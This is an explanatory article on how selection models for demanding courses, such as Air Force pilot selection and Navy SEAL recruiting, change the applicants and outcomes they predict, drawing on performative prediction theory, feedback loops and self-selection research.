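# How Selection Models for Demanding Training Change the People and Outcomes They Predict

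## What is a selection model, and how can it change what it predicts?

A selection model is a rule or statistical formula that scores applicants by their predicted success in a course. Armed forces use these models to choose trainee pilots and special operations candidates, and universities use them to choose students. Some schools also score pupils already enrolled to decide who gets extra help. Hard courses are expensive, and a trainee who leaves halfway has taken a place that somebody else might have used better.

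Analysts build the model from records of earlier entrants. They identify which facts known at the time of application were associated with success, and they assume that the same pattern will hold for the next group. But using the model affects the next group. Applicants find out what counts, instructors may see the scores, and the course gets results only for the people whom the score let in. Machine learning researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the population or the outcomes it is about.

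### An invented course

Imagine a hard course with 1,000 applicants a year. The staff admit 200 of them, and 100 of the 200 graduate.

Every applicant runs a timed distance and takes a written test. The run time and test result are the predictors (machine learning researchers call them features), the facts about an applicant that the model uses. The criterion is the outcome the staff want to predict, here graduation. The staff combine the two results into one score and normally reject applicants who fall below a set level, the cut score. Attrition, which means leaving before the end through quitting, failing or injury, is 50 percent on this course.

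To check how well the score predicts, the staff compute a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between a predictor or score and the criterion. Zero means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose they split the 200 entrants into a top half and a bottom half by score. If 65 people in the top half graduate and 35 in the bottom half do, the correlation between being in the top half and graduating is .30. Even with that correlation, 35 of the 100 high scorers fail.

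A figure like that is ordinary. Under a rule of thumb from the US Department of Labor, a coefficient above .35 is "very beneficial", one from .21 to .35 is "likely to be useful", and one below .11 is unlikely to be useful. For job performance, a different criterion from finishing a course, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports average coefficients of .42 for structured interviews, .40 for tests of job knowledge, .31 for general cognitive ability (a later estimate is .23) and .21 for conscientiousness. Combinations of common predictors average .47. These estimates are mostly lower than those psychologists had relied on since 1998, partly because earlier reviews overcorrected for range restriction, the reduced spread of scores among people who have already passed a selection. The estimates also vary considerably between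 settings, so a course cannot assume that the average applies to it.

### What the models look like in practice

The simplest kind of selection model is a weighted sum. The US Air Force has used one, the Pilot Candidate Selection Method, since 1993. It combines scores from the pilot section of a written officer test, scores from several computer tests of coordination and spatial sense, and a code for hours already flown. Analysts used regression to choose the weights that predict who would complete training. The result is a percentile from 1 to 99, and the cut score is 10.

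Trent and Aguilar (2020), in *Validation of the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM)*, checked the score against 888 trainees, of whom 738 completed primary training and 150 did not. The validity coefficient was .39, or .42 after a correction for range restriction. In a larger set of 6,911 trainees from 2007 to 2018, about 17 percent left. Attrition was 63.2 percent among those below the cut and 2.3 percent among those who scored 90 or more. (The trainees below the cut had presumably come in on waivers, or before the rule applied to them, so the 63.2 percent may not describe the ordinary rejected applicant.)

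Newer models use machine learning. In *Predicting success in United States Air Force pilot training* (2022, first appeared in 2021), Jenkins, Caballero and Hill tried a range of techniques on past candidates. The best was a large collection of partly random decision trees, which predicted success with nearly 94 percent accuracy. By comparison, if attrition was near the 17 percent that Trent and Aguilar found, a rule that predicts graduation for everybody would be right about 83 percent of the time. The most important features were the type of degree and the commissioning source, which is the programme through which the candidate became an officer. Jenkins and colleagues offered the model to support human selectors, not to replace them. A successor study, *Responsible Machine Learning for United States Air Force Pilot Candidate Selection* (2024), built its models into a support system for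 selection boards.

By 2019, US Special Operations Command had begun to collect almost everything that privacy rules allowed about candidates for the Marine Raiders, the Marine Corps' special operations force, and to follow those candidates through selection. *SOCOM Is Using AI to Search for the Ideal MARSOC Raider* (Seck, 2019) reports that the command's chief data officer, David Spirk, wanted to use the resulting predictions in recruiting as well as in selection. He hoped for a first usable product in about six months, but there were no results yet. He gave a made-up example of what the software might find, which was that every Marine Raider is from Arkansas.

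If recruiters had acted on that pattern by going to Arkansas, more Arkansans would have applied, and a larger share of the next graduates would have come from Arkansas, even if Arkansans were no better at the course. An analyst who then updated the model would have found a stronger pattern than before.

### Four routes from the model back to its data

More recruits from Arkansas is one way for a model to alter the data behind its next version. There are at least three others, and all four can operate on the invented course:

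- Who applies: word gets round that the run counts heavily, 200 slow runners decide not to bother, and next year's pool is smaller and faster.
- What applicants do beforehand: the same 1,000 people apply, but they have drilled the written test for two months and their scores are higher.
- Whose outcomes the course records: the staff learn whether each of the 200 entrants graduated, and never learn how the other 800 would have done.
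- How staff treat the people they admit: instructors see the scores and give more of their time to the 50 highest scorers, and more of those 50 graduate than otherwise would have.

Computer scientists have arrived at a similar list. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the feedback in them by the part of the process it affects. In one case, a group with a low college admission rate one year sends fewer applicants the next, and may eventually disappear from the pool. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025), an economics paper, makes the same point about employers. It models two identical firms that each announce a test and a rule for passing it. Candidates, who know their own ability, then decide where to apply, so the difficulty of the test affects who applies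 as well as who passes.

Preparation can change a person's actual characteristics or only the observable signs of them, a distinction Pagan and colleagues draw for feedback. A runner who trains for months gets fitter, while one who learns how to pace a particular distance may just get a better time. The room for either kind of change depends on the predictor. Sackett and colleagues point out that many of the strongest predictors, such as tests of job knowledge, respond to study and practice more readily than cognitive ability or personality does. The Air Force's code for flying hours is one example of a predictor that applicants can prepare for. Trent and Aguilar found that 52.8 percent of applicants had no flying experience, and anyone with the money can buy some.

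The way people are treated after a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. A lender who charges a borrower more interest because the borrower is predicted to default makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the opposite case in hospitals. A model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, the staff follow up, and the patient is not readmitted. The prediction may have been sound, but it looks wrong in the records. An instructor with a list of weak trainees could cause either result, by giving up on them or by tutoring them.

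### Changed people and changed records

These routes differ in what changes. Treatment can change a person, and so can preparation, though preparation sometimes changes only the score. When slow runners stay away, the mix of applicants changes even though the individuals don't. The gap in recorded outcomes can arise without any change in people.

Suppose that 200 of the 800 rejected applicants would have graduated if the staff had let them in. Then 300 of the 1,000 applicants, or 30 percent, were capable of finishing. But the course has outcomes only for the 200 people it admitted, half of whom graduated, so an analyst who treated them as a fair sample of applicants would put the figure at 50 percent. Since nobody trained harder, stayed away or got extra help, the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes of the rejected applicants.

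Retraining on such records can make things worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, adapted here to a course. All 1,000 applicants would graduate if admitted, but only 100 of them hold a flying licence. The model has one adjustable weight, between zero and some maximum, which raises licence holders' scores and lowers everyone else's by the same amount. The staff admit anyone who scores zero or above.

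If the analyst had results for all 1,000 people, the best-fitting weight would be zero, because most of the graduates have no licence. But start with any weight above zero and only the 100 licence holders get in. They all graduate. An analyst who refits the model to those 100 people will push the weight up to the maximum, since nothing in the records counts against it. The model is now as wrong as its range allows, and it has a perfect record among the people it admitted. (The example is a worst case, made for a proof. How far real courses fall into the same trap is a separate matter.)

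When the population changes, how much worse the old model performs depends on the kind of change. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish covariate shift, in which different people turn up but the link between features and outcomes holds, from concept shift, in which the link itself changes. If slow runners stay away but a given run time still goes with the same chance of graduating, that is covariate shift, and the old weights may still work. If coaching raises written scores and does nothing else, that is concept shift, because a score of 80 no longer goes with the same chance of graduating as before.

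The pass rate alone does not show what effect a selection model has had. If 120 of next year's 200 entrants graduate instead of 100, the reason may be a better model, but it could also be stronger applicants, better-prepared ones, or instructors who worked harder with people they believed in.

### The older idea

Sociologists and economists worried about predictions of this kind long before anyone trained a model. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named the idea, describing an initially false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Merton's parable is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. A footnote adds the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come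 true.

One of Merton's examples was a selection rule. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. With so many other jobs closed to them, thousands of Black workers took the ones that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists pointed to this as proof. Merton also noted that strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where Black workers had since gained admission to unions. This was evidence that exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, and a selector who never relaxes the rule would not get it.

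This left open whether a forecast that people hear and react to can ever be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that an economic forecast could not. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani argued that such a forecast could be right, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps quiet, from a public one, which can alter the result, and asked whether some public prediction would still come true after people reacted to it.

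Suppose the staff of the invented course announce what share of the 200 entrants they expect to graduate, and a lower forecast makes more people quit. Suppose also that the share who actually graduate is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the forecast. If the staff announce 80 percent, 62 percent graduate, and if they announce 20 percent, 38 percent do. If they announce 50 percent, 50 percent graduate, so the forecast is correct even though it influenced the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that other formulas also allow a correct forecast, as long as the result responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. If the result is plotted against the forecast, both running from 0 to 100 percent, an unbroken line from one side of the square to the other must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

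Such a forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know the whole response in advance, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a fuller model of an uncertain economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

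A selection model gives every applicant a separate prediction, whereas the forecasts of 1954 were single announcements about a total, such as a price or a vote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that individual predictions can alter people's features as well as their outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the old question for individual predictions that affect outcomes only, and reached a more optimistic answer than Morgenstern's. A forecaster can always find predictions that remain accurate on average after they have had their effect, using reasonable amounts of data and computing. But those predictions may explain none of the differences between people. If the staff give each of the 200 entrants a 50 percent chance and 100 graduate, the forecast is accurate on average but doesn't help the staff choose between any two entrants.

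## What does the theory say about retraining a model on the data it produced?

When a model becomes less accurate over time, most organisations retrain it on newer records. If the old model helped to produce those records, it isn't obvious that retraining will ever settle on one model, or that this model will be any good. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions for both in the paper that gave performative prediction its name. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have surveyed the research that followed.

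### The distribution map

The symbol θ stands for a model's adjustable settings, such as the weights that the invented course puts on the run and the written test. Ordinary statistical analysis assumes that applicants and their outcomes come from one fixed population, whatever θ the staff choose. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues instead let the population depend on θ. They write D(θ) for the population of people and outcomes that results when the staff use the model with those settings, and they call the function D the distribution map. If the staff double the weight on the run, D gives the new pool of applicants, their new scores and their new results, but not the reasons for the changes.

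The basic version of the theory simplifies by assuming that a given model always produces the same population, regardless of which models came before it, and that only the model changes the population. It therefore leaves out outside events, such as a recession that doubles the number of applicants.

To judge a model, the analyst picks a loss, ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly the model with settings θ does on a person z. The performative risk is the average loss over the population that the model itself produces:

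PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, the analyst can reduce the risk in two ways. One is to fit the current population better, such as by discovering that a swimming test predicts graduation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this learning. The other is to change the population so that it is easier to predict, which they call steering. This would happen if instructors gave up on everyone with a low score and those people then failed as predicted.

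A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. If the model has no effect on the data, the same model is both stable and optimal, but otherwise the two can be far apart, even in a very simple course.

### A course that coaches according to its forecast

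Suppose a course has no predictors, so it predicts the same pass probability, θ, for everyone. The staff think coaching is wasted on people who are going to fail, so they provide more of it when θ is higher. The true pass rate is then 0.2 + 0.5θ, which ranges from 20 percent with no coaching to 70 percent with full coaching.

The analyst starts with a forecast of 0.2. At that forecast, trainees get some coaching, and 30 percent pass. The analyst retrains the model on this result, so it now forecasts 0.3, and 35 percent pass. The next forecasts are 0.35 and 0.375. They eventually settle at 0.4, where the model is stable because its forecast matches the pass rate.

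The optimal one minimizes the average loss, where a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the outcome and θ. A share 0.2 + 0.5θ of the trainees pass, each with a loss of (1 − θ)², and the rest fail, each with a loss of θ². The average loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest when θ is zero.

| Forecast θ | Pass rate that results | Expected squared error |
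|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 (starting point) | 30% | 0.22 |
| 0.4 (stable) | 40% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.30 |

So the most accurate policy is to predict that everybody will fail. This forecast is wrong about the 20 percent who pass, but its overall error is still lower because outcomes are more uniform at a 20 percent pass rate than at 40 percent. The optimal model is not stable, either, because an analyst who compared it with the results would raise the forecast to 0.2, and the coaching would begin again.

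A course exists to produce graduates, and here the most accurate forecast produces half as many as the stable one. The forecast that produces the most graduates has the largest error. (Full coaching might not be worth what it costs, but the squared error can't settle that, since it takes no account of either graduates or costs.)

The conflict takes a different form if the staff coach the people they expect to fail. If the pass rate is 0.9 − 0.5θ, retraining from 0.2 now overshoots to 0.8, then moves to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.575, and eventually settles at 0.6. Error is lowest at 0.575, so the stable model is close to optimal. But the pass rate is highest, at 90 percent, when the model forecasts that everyone will fail, and that forecast is wrong for nine people in ten.

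An organisation can write its real aim into the loss. Perdomo gives the example of a loss that rewards good outcomes, whatever the forecast was. In the original coaching course, the best θ would then be 1. That θ is an instruction to coach everybody rather than a forecast, and nobody should use it to estimate how many will pass. Fybish and Susnjak report a related dispute over whether to welcome performativity or correct for it. Khosrowi, whom they cite, finds neither position satisfactory, because welcoming it may let people's values undermine a model's credibility, while correcting for it may throw away real benefits.

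### How retraining can raise a validity coefficient

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also give an example in which different people get different predictions. It can be adapted to the 200 entrants of the invented course, where 65 percent of the top half by score and 35 percent of the bottom half graduated. In this version, the model predicts a graduation probability of 0.5 + θ for the top half and 0.5 − θ for the bottom half. The best fit to the old records is θ = 0.15.

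Now suppose that instructors respond to the predictions, so that the top half's graduation rate rises by a quarter of θ and the bottom half's falls by the same amount. In the first year the rates are 68.75 and 31.25 percent. As the analyst retrains the model, the gap widens a little more, and θ settles at 0.20, with rates of 70 and 30 percent.

The validity coefficient has risen from .30 to .40, which moves the score from "likely to be useful" to "very beneficial" under the Department of Labor's rule of thumb. But the staff learn no more about applicants from the score than they did before, and the course still graduates 100 people out of 200.

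The optimal model makes more extreme predictions than the stable one. Squared error is lowest at θ = 0.30, where the model predicts 80 and 20 percent and the actual rates are 72.5 and 27.5 percent. The exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the halves, which makes outcomes easier to predict. An analyst who tuned this model for accuracy in use would overstate the differences between trainees, and the validity coefficient would rise again, to .45.

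### When retraining settles

The convergence theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population moves when the model changes. If the staff change the settings by some amount, the population moves by at most ε times that amount. (The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change to people's records that would turn one population into the other.) On a course, ε is large if a small change in the weight on the run transforms who applies or how instructors behave.
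- Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the records can alter the direction and strength of the pull on the settings. With a low β, a few surprising results, such as fast runners who fail, can't drag the weights very far.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best fit. With a high γ, the records point clearly to one set of weights. If several quite different weightings fit almost equally well, γ is low or zero, and small changes in the records can produce large changes in the model.

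The theorem says that if εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After k rounds,

distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

In the original coaching course, ε is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.5. The forecast starts 0.2 away from the stable value, and each retraining halves the distance, to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. After ten rounds it is about 0.0002.

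The proof compares two different models, each refitted to the population it produces. The two populations can't be very different, because ε limits the effect of the model on its population, and β limits how differently they pull on the settings. The curvature γ keeps the refitted models near each other. If the ratio is below 1, the refitted models are always closer together than the original two were, so repeated refitting must converge to a single model.

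If any of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. Suppose the staff coach everyone when the forecast is below 50 percent and nobody otherwise, and that 70 percent pass with coaching and 30 percent without. A forecast of 30 percent brings coaching, so 70 percent pass. The analyst retrains the model on that result and the forecast rises to 70 percent, so the coaching stops and 30 percent pass. The forecast alternates between 30 and 70 percent forever, and each retrained forecast is wrong for the following year.

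Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed cut-off, which breaks the sensitivity condition because a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets that attention. The problem may be milder when trainees' predictions are widely spread, since a small change in the model then moves only a few of them across the cut-off.

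Retraining can also fail when the population barely responds. If the loss is a straight line, the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range, and a slight shift in the records can move it to the other end. Analysts can add curvature by penalizing large weights, but the model then fits the data somewhat less well. A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee failure, though, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that if any one of the conditions is dropped, retraining fails in some cases.

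So far the analyst has known the whole population D(θ), but a real course has data from only one intake at a time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining on samples will probably get close to the stable model and stay there, if the samples are large enough and the sensitivity is below half the previous limit. But the sample size their guarantee requires grows very fast with the number of predictors. With ten predictors and one outcome, halving the guaranteed distance from the stable model takes about 2,000 times as many people. That is a worst case, and a simple model may need far fewer, but a course with 200 entrants a year can't rely on the guarantee.

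An analyst can also refit a model without putting it into use. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) centers on this distinction between updating a model's settings and deploying the new model. Only deployment shifts the population. A course can therefore refit privately as each result comes in, or collect results from several intakes before announcing a change. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying after every update works well when the population responds weakly, but waiting for more data converges faster when it responds strongly.

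### Stable, calibrated and useless

Checking whether a model is stable is fairly easy. The staff use it for a while, refit it to the results, and see whether the settings change. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never challenge it. The check doesn't show how another model would have done with the population that it would have produced. (On a selective course, the results also leave out everyone the model rejected.)

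Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how much the loss can change when a person's record changes. For the original coaching course, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. Because forecasts can only run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.5 is not very informative. The bound becomes useful when the population hardly responds to the model, but the problem also matters least in that case.

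Perdomo found that when predictions affect only outcomes (a case called outcome performativity), a forecaster can always stay accurate on average, even if outcomes respond to predictions with sudden jumps. The predictions can also be calibrated, so that about 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent chance of passing do pass, and his method can require this within many subgroups too. The method first makes predictions one person at a time, correcting for its past errors, and keeps every prediction rule it used. For each new person after that, it picks one of those rules at random.

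The random choice is necessary. Perdomo gives an example with no predictors in which no single forecast is ever right. If the forecast p is 0.5 or less, the pass rate is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, the pass rate is p − 0.01. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, and no test that varies smoothly with the forecast will find more than a negligible error. These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

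The example can include predictors if each kind of person responds to forecasts in the same way. Suppose two groups of trainees, equal in size, differ only in the colour of their boots. If the staff forecast about a 50 percent chance of passing for everyone, half of each group passes. The forecasts are calibrated and the validity coefficient is zero. If the staff forecast 0 percent for brown boots and 100 percent for black boots, 1 percent of the brown-booted trainees pass and 99 percent of the black-booted ones do. These forecasts are also nearly calibrated, but the validity coefficient is .98. No real course responds this strongly to a forecast, but the example shows that a calibrated model may not distinguish between people who pass and people who fail, and that when it does, its forecasts may have created the difference.

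### Populations that take years to respond

Applicants to a demanding course may have been preparing for years, and instructors take time to change their habits. The basic framework, however, assumes that the population has finished responding to the model before anyone collects new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes extensions that drop this assumption by making the next population depend on the current one as well as on the model.

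In one version, a fixed share of the population responds to the new model at each step and everyone else stays as they were. If half of the response happens with each intake in the original coaching course, the first forecast of 0.2 raises the pass rate from 20 to 25 percent, instead of to 30. The next rates are about 29 and 32 percent. Retraining still ends at 40 percent, but getting within one percentage point takes 11 intakes, or 11 years at one intake a year, compared with five intakes when everyone responds at once.

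A different version divides the population into groups with different delays, so some people respond to this year's model and others to last year's or the one before. This seems closer to how news of a selection rule would spread between schools or military units. An analyst who changed the model every year would then see a mixture of responses to several models.

A slow response is easy to miss, because a small change after one intake can look like no effect. Even when staff know what the final population will be like, the model that suits it may do badly in the years before, and researchers have proposed temporary models for that period. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they know of no solution for an organisation that has to learn from real intakes and might wait impractically long for a good model.

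### Performative power

How much predictions change a population depends partly on who makes them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power. It is defined for a group of people, a set of changes an organisation could make, and a way to measure the difference between two versions of a person's data. Each possible change would alter the group's data by some average amount per person, and the organisation's performative power is the largest of these averages.

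For example, an air force could double the credit it gives for flying hours. If applicants would log 15 more hours on average in response, the air force's performative power over flying hours is at least 15. It might be higher, since another change to the rule could have a larger effect.

An air force is usually the only employer in its country that trains fighter pilots, so applicants must meet its requirements or give up, and those who want the job badly will work hard to meet them. A college that announced extra credit for a second language would probably see much less change, since its applicants are also applying to colleges that haven't changed their rules. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report the same pattern in a simple economic model. A monopoly has the most performative power, and outside options reduce it, leaving none for either of two firms that offer perfect substitutes.

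Real colleges aren't perfect substitutes, so most of them must have some power to influence applicants. If they all rely on the same admissions test, together they may influence applicants as strongly as a monopoly would, even though none could alone. Fybish and Susnjak give universities with separate admissions models as an example of several models acting on one population, and note that the dynamics in such cases can become unstable.

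Outside options matter less once a trainee has enrolled. A small college may have no influence over how applicants spend their summers, but it decides which of its students get tutoring, so its performative power over their results could be as great as an air force's.

An organisation's performative power also limits how much it can gain by steering the population. Under some conditions on the loss, a model fitted to current data has nearly the lowest possible performative risk if the organisation has little power, and exactly the lowest if it has none. A college that can't influence its applicants can therefore treat them as a fixed population, at least when deciding whom to admit, but an air force may be badly wrong to do the same if it has more power over its applicants.

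### Nobody has the map

The main objection to this theory is that the distribution map is almost never available. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has collected one from real deployments. An organisation would have to use many different models and record the population that followed each, which would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would still know nothing about the models it hadn't tried. An air force that changes its formula once a decade, for example, would add only one point to its map in that time.

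Researchers have mostly invented the map instead of measuring it. To test their theorem, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues added a formula for how borrowers would adjust their finances to real credit records. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the invented response was weak and diverged when it was too strong. These results confirm the theorem, but they are not evidence about how borrowers behave, let alone trainees.

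The conditions are hard to check for the same reason. An analyst can calculate β and γ from the loss, given the range of the data. But ε is a limit on the response to any change to the model, including changes that nobody has made. The basic framework also lets the population respond to the model's exact settings, although most applicants will have heard only rumours about what counts.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that performativity is the normal condition of applied machine learning, not a technical problem to solve, and that the right response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". This is a fair criticism of any organisation that would stop paying attention once its model had stabilised. But staff who stay engaged still have to decide every year whether to retrain, and the coaching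 example shows that retraining can lead to a result they wouldn't have chosen.

A more practical reply is to estimate the map with a simple formula. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure by Lin and Zrnic in which an organisation tries a range of models, fits a formula to the results, and finds the best model according to that formula. Suppose the staff of the coaching course didn't know that the pass rate was 0.2 + 0.5θ. They could coach one intake of 200 as if the forecast were 0.2 and another as if it were 0.6. If 30 percent of the first intake and 50 percent of the second passed, the estimated slope would be 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.24. That is precise enough to conclude that retraining would settle, provided the response is a straight line.

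Two intakes won't reveal a jump in the true response, however large they are. Lin and Zrnic separate this kind of error, which comes from using the wrong formula, from small-sample error, which shrinks as data accumulate. They argue that a roughly right formula can still beat methods that assume no formula, because those methods improve so slowly as data accumulate. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another approach, which guards against a wrong formula by choosing the model with the best worst-case performance over a set of maps close to the estimated one.

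The problem is much easier when predictions affect only outcomes, as when instructors respond to the scores of trainees they already have. The analyst then needs only the chance that a given kind of trainee passes after receiving a given prediction, not the full map. The staff can estimate this chance by recording each prediction with the trainee's predictors and result, and treating the prediction as another predictor.

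Ordinary records often can't show how predictions affect outcomes. If one fixed formula produced every prediction, trainees with the same predictors always got the same prediction, so the data may not show what a different prediction would have done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list exceptions, including formulas that give only a few distinct outputs and predictions with deliberate randomness added. To measure the effect of its predictions, a course would therefore have to vary some of the predictions its instructors see and record which ones it varied.

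For organisations that can't do any of this, Fybish and Susnjak offer a simple grid. Staff rate how strongly a model affects its data, and how much the consequences matter, as low, medium or high. A sole employer with a published cut score would probably rate high on both. The ratings are rough judgements, and they can't show whether retraining will converge, but staff can make them before the first intake arrives.

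## Does a known selection rule change who applies and who stays?

People can respond to a selection rule without changing anything about themselves, by choosing not to apply, withholding a test score, or joining the course and then quitting. Researchers call these choices self-selection, and each one changes the data used to build the next model.

### When applying is worth the trouble

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models the decision to apply. In the model, an organisation trains a classifier on past records to accept or reject each applicant. Accepted applicants take a trial that reveals for certain whether they are qualified, and the organisation keeps everyone who is. For a demanding course, the classifier decides who gets in and the course is the trial.

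The candidates want to graduate, but the course takes time and effort whether they graduate or not. They don't know whether the classifier will accept them or whether they are qualified. They do have one published figure for their group, such as people in the same occupation. This figure is the classifier's precision, meaning the share of the past candidates it accepts who are qualified.

Suppose a candidate values graduating at 1 and counts the burden of attending the course as c. A candidate who gets in can expect to gain the group's precision minus c. A rejected candidate loses nothing, because the model assumes that applying is no burden. So applying is worthwhile if the precision is at least c, whatever the chance of getting in.

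A tougher screen can therefore attract more applicants. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 could graduate, and c is 0.6. If the course admits everyone, only 30 percent of the group can expect to graduate, so nobody applies. If a classifier accepts 20 people, including 14 who could graduate, the precision is 70 percent, which is above c, so all 100 apply. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an organisation could scrap its screening and appear to offer everybody an equal chance while discouraging groups with low pass rates from applying.

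Two equally accurate classifiers can also attract different people. The one above makes 22 mistakes: it accepts 6 people who would fail and rejects 16 who would graduate. A second classifier might accept 50 people, including 29 who could graduate. It also makes 22 mistakes, but its precision is only 58 percent, so nobody in the group applies.

An organisation that understands this can choose its applicants in advance. If the classifier can add or subtract points for each group, and no group would find the course worthwhile without a screen, the most accurate classifier is one that attracts a single group, the one whose results it can predict best. Horowitz and colleagues tried this on two public datasets with simulated applicants. In one test with four groups and a cost of 0.7, an ordinary classifier attracted three groups on average and was right about 85.2 percent of the people who applied.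 A classifier trained to anticipate self-selection was right about 91.1 percent, and usually attracted only one group. (On the other dataset, with a cost of 0.8, the ordinary classifier attracted nobody at all.)

As a safeguard, the researchers propose requiring the classifier to accept the same share of every group. Groups then become willing to apply in order of their underlying pass rates, regardless of which classifier is used, and a government could subsidize the costs of a group it wanted to bring in. In the four-group test, however, fewer than one group applied on average under this rule, so without the subsidy the rule limited the organisation's power but didn't widen the applicant pool.

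All of this behaviour comes from a formula, and some of its assumptions fit a military course badly. It assumes that everyone in a group faces the same cost and makes the same choice, and that applying is free. But someone who wants to join a special operations unit may have to spend months getting fit before anybody looks at the application. The chance of getting in matters a great deal to that person, so a tougher screen might well deter them.

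### A course that few people have heard of

The model also assumes that candidates know the course exists. This is often untrue for Air Force Special Warfare, which trains people for ground combat jobs such as pararescue and combat control. Robson, Krueger and colleagues (2024) studied this force in the RAND Corporation report *Recruiting for U.S. Air Force Special Warfare*. According to the Military.com article *Air Force Has a Problem Recruiting for Special Warfare Jobs*, RAND found that 58 percent of the American public had never heard of Air Force Special Warfare and another 24 percent knew only the name. Only 4 percent had never heard of the Navy SEALs.

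Historically, fewer than 30 percent of special warfare candidates have completed initial skills training, so the Air Force needs a large pool of recruits. In the 2023 fiscal year it cancelled a class for lack of recruits, and at one point recruiters had reached just 57 percent of their annual goal, which the Air Force Accessions Center's *Special Warfare Training Wing hosts recruiter immersion* describes as a 20-year low. By 2025 the shortage had eased, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF, USSF Hit Recruiting Goals* quotes the Air Force's chief of staff as saying that more special warfare candidates were awaiting training than ever before. Recruiting had improved across the armed forces, so the pool may have grown for reasons unrelated to how the Air Force selects people.

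Some trainees told RAND that they had joined partly because the force was obscure. One liked having a crucial job that the outside world didn't know about. A publicity campaign would bring in people with other motives, and a model built on the records of trainees who had sought out a little-known job might not work as well for these new applicants.

### The Navy recruits water polo players

The SEALs were short of recruits despite their fame. Earlier generations had volunteered without being recruited, and the SEALs set up a recruiting arm only in late 2005, according to Coronado Times' *Study points SEAL recruiters toward athletes*. By early 2010 they had missed their goals for enlisted SEALs in two of the previous four years. In the autumn of 2009 the Navy hired the polling company Gallup for nearly $500,000 to find out who would make the best candidates.

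KPBS (2010) reported that the training lasted 21 weeks and that about 67 percent of trainees dropped out. Gallup found that water polo players were the most likely to pass, followed by triathletes, lacrosse players, boxers, rugby players, swimmers and wrestlers. According to an Associated Press story on Chess Daily News (2010), water polo players were about twice as likely to pass as other people.

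Chess players did even better, but accounts differ on which ones. The Associated Press reported that the odds of passing triple for water polo players who are also fairly good at chess, while the Coronado Times reported that they triple for anyone who plays chess. Neither can mean that the chance of passing is three times the general rate, because about 33 percent of trainees passed, and three times that is 99 percent. If the odds triple from 1:2 to 3:2, the chance of passing rises to a more believable 60 percent.

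The Navy began to recruit heavily among high school and college water polo players. A *Swimming World* article, copied to a swimmers' forum under the title *No surprise here*, describes how the SEALs formed a relationship with USA Water Polo because its players succeeded more often in training. Seven years after the study, the SEALs were still telling recruits that the same seven sports improved their chances, though the claim had changed a little. Swimmers Daily's *Some sports have better chance in SEALS* (2017) reports that water polo players' chances double if they played in college.

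Presumably, most of the water polo players Gallup studied had volunteered without anyone recruiting them for their sport, and they strongly wanted to become SEALs. A recruiter who visits a college water polo team can't be sure that its players want the same.

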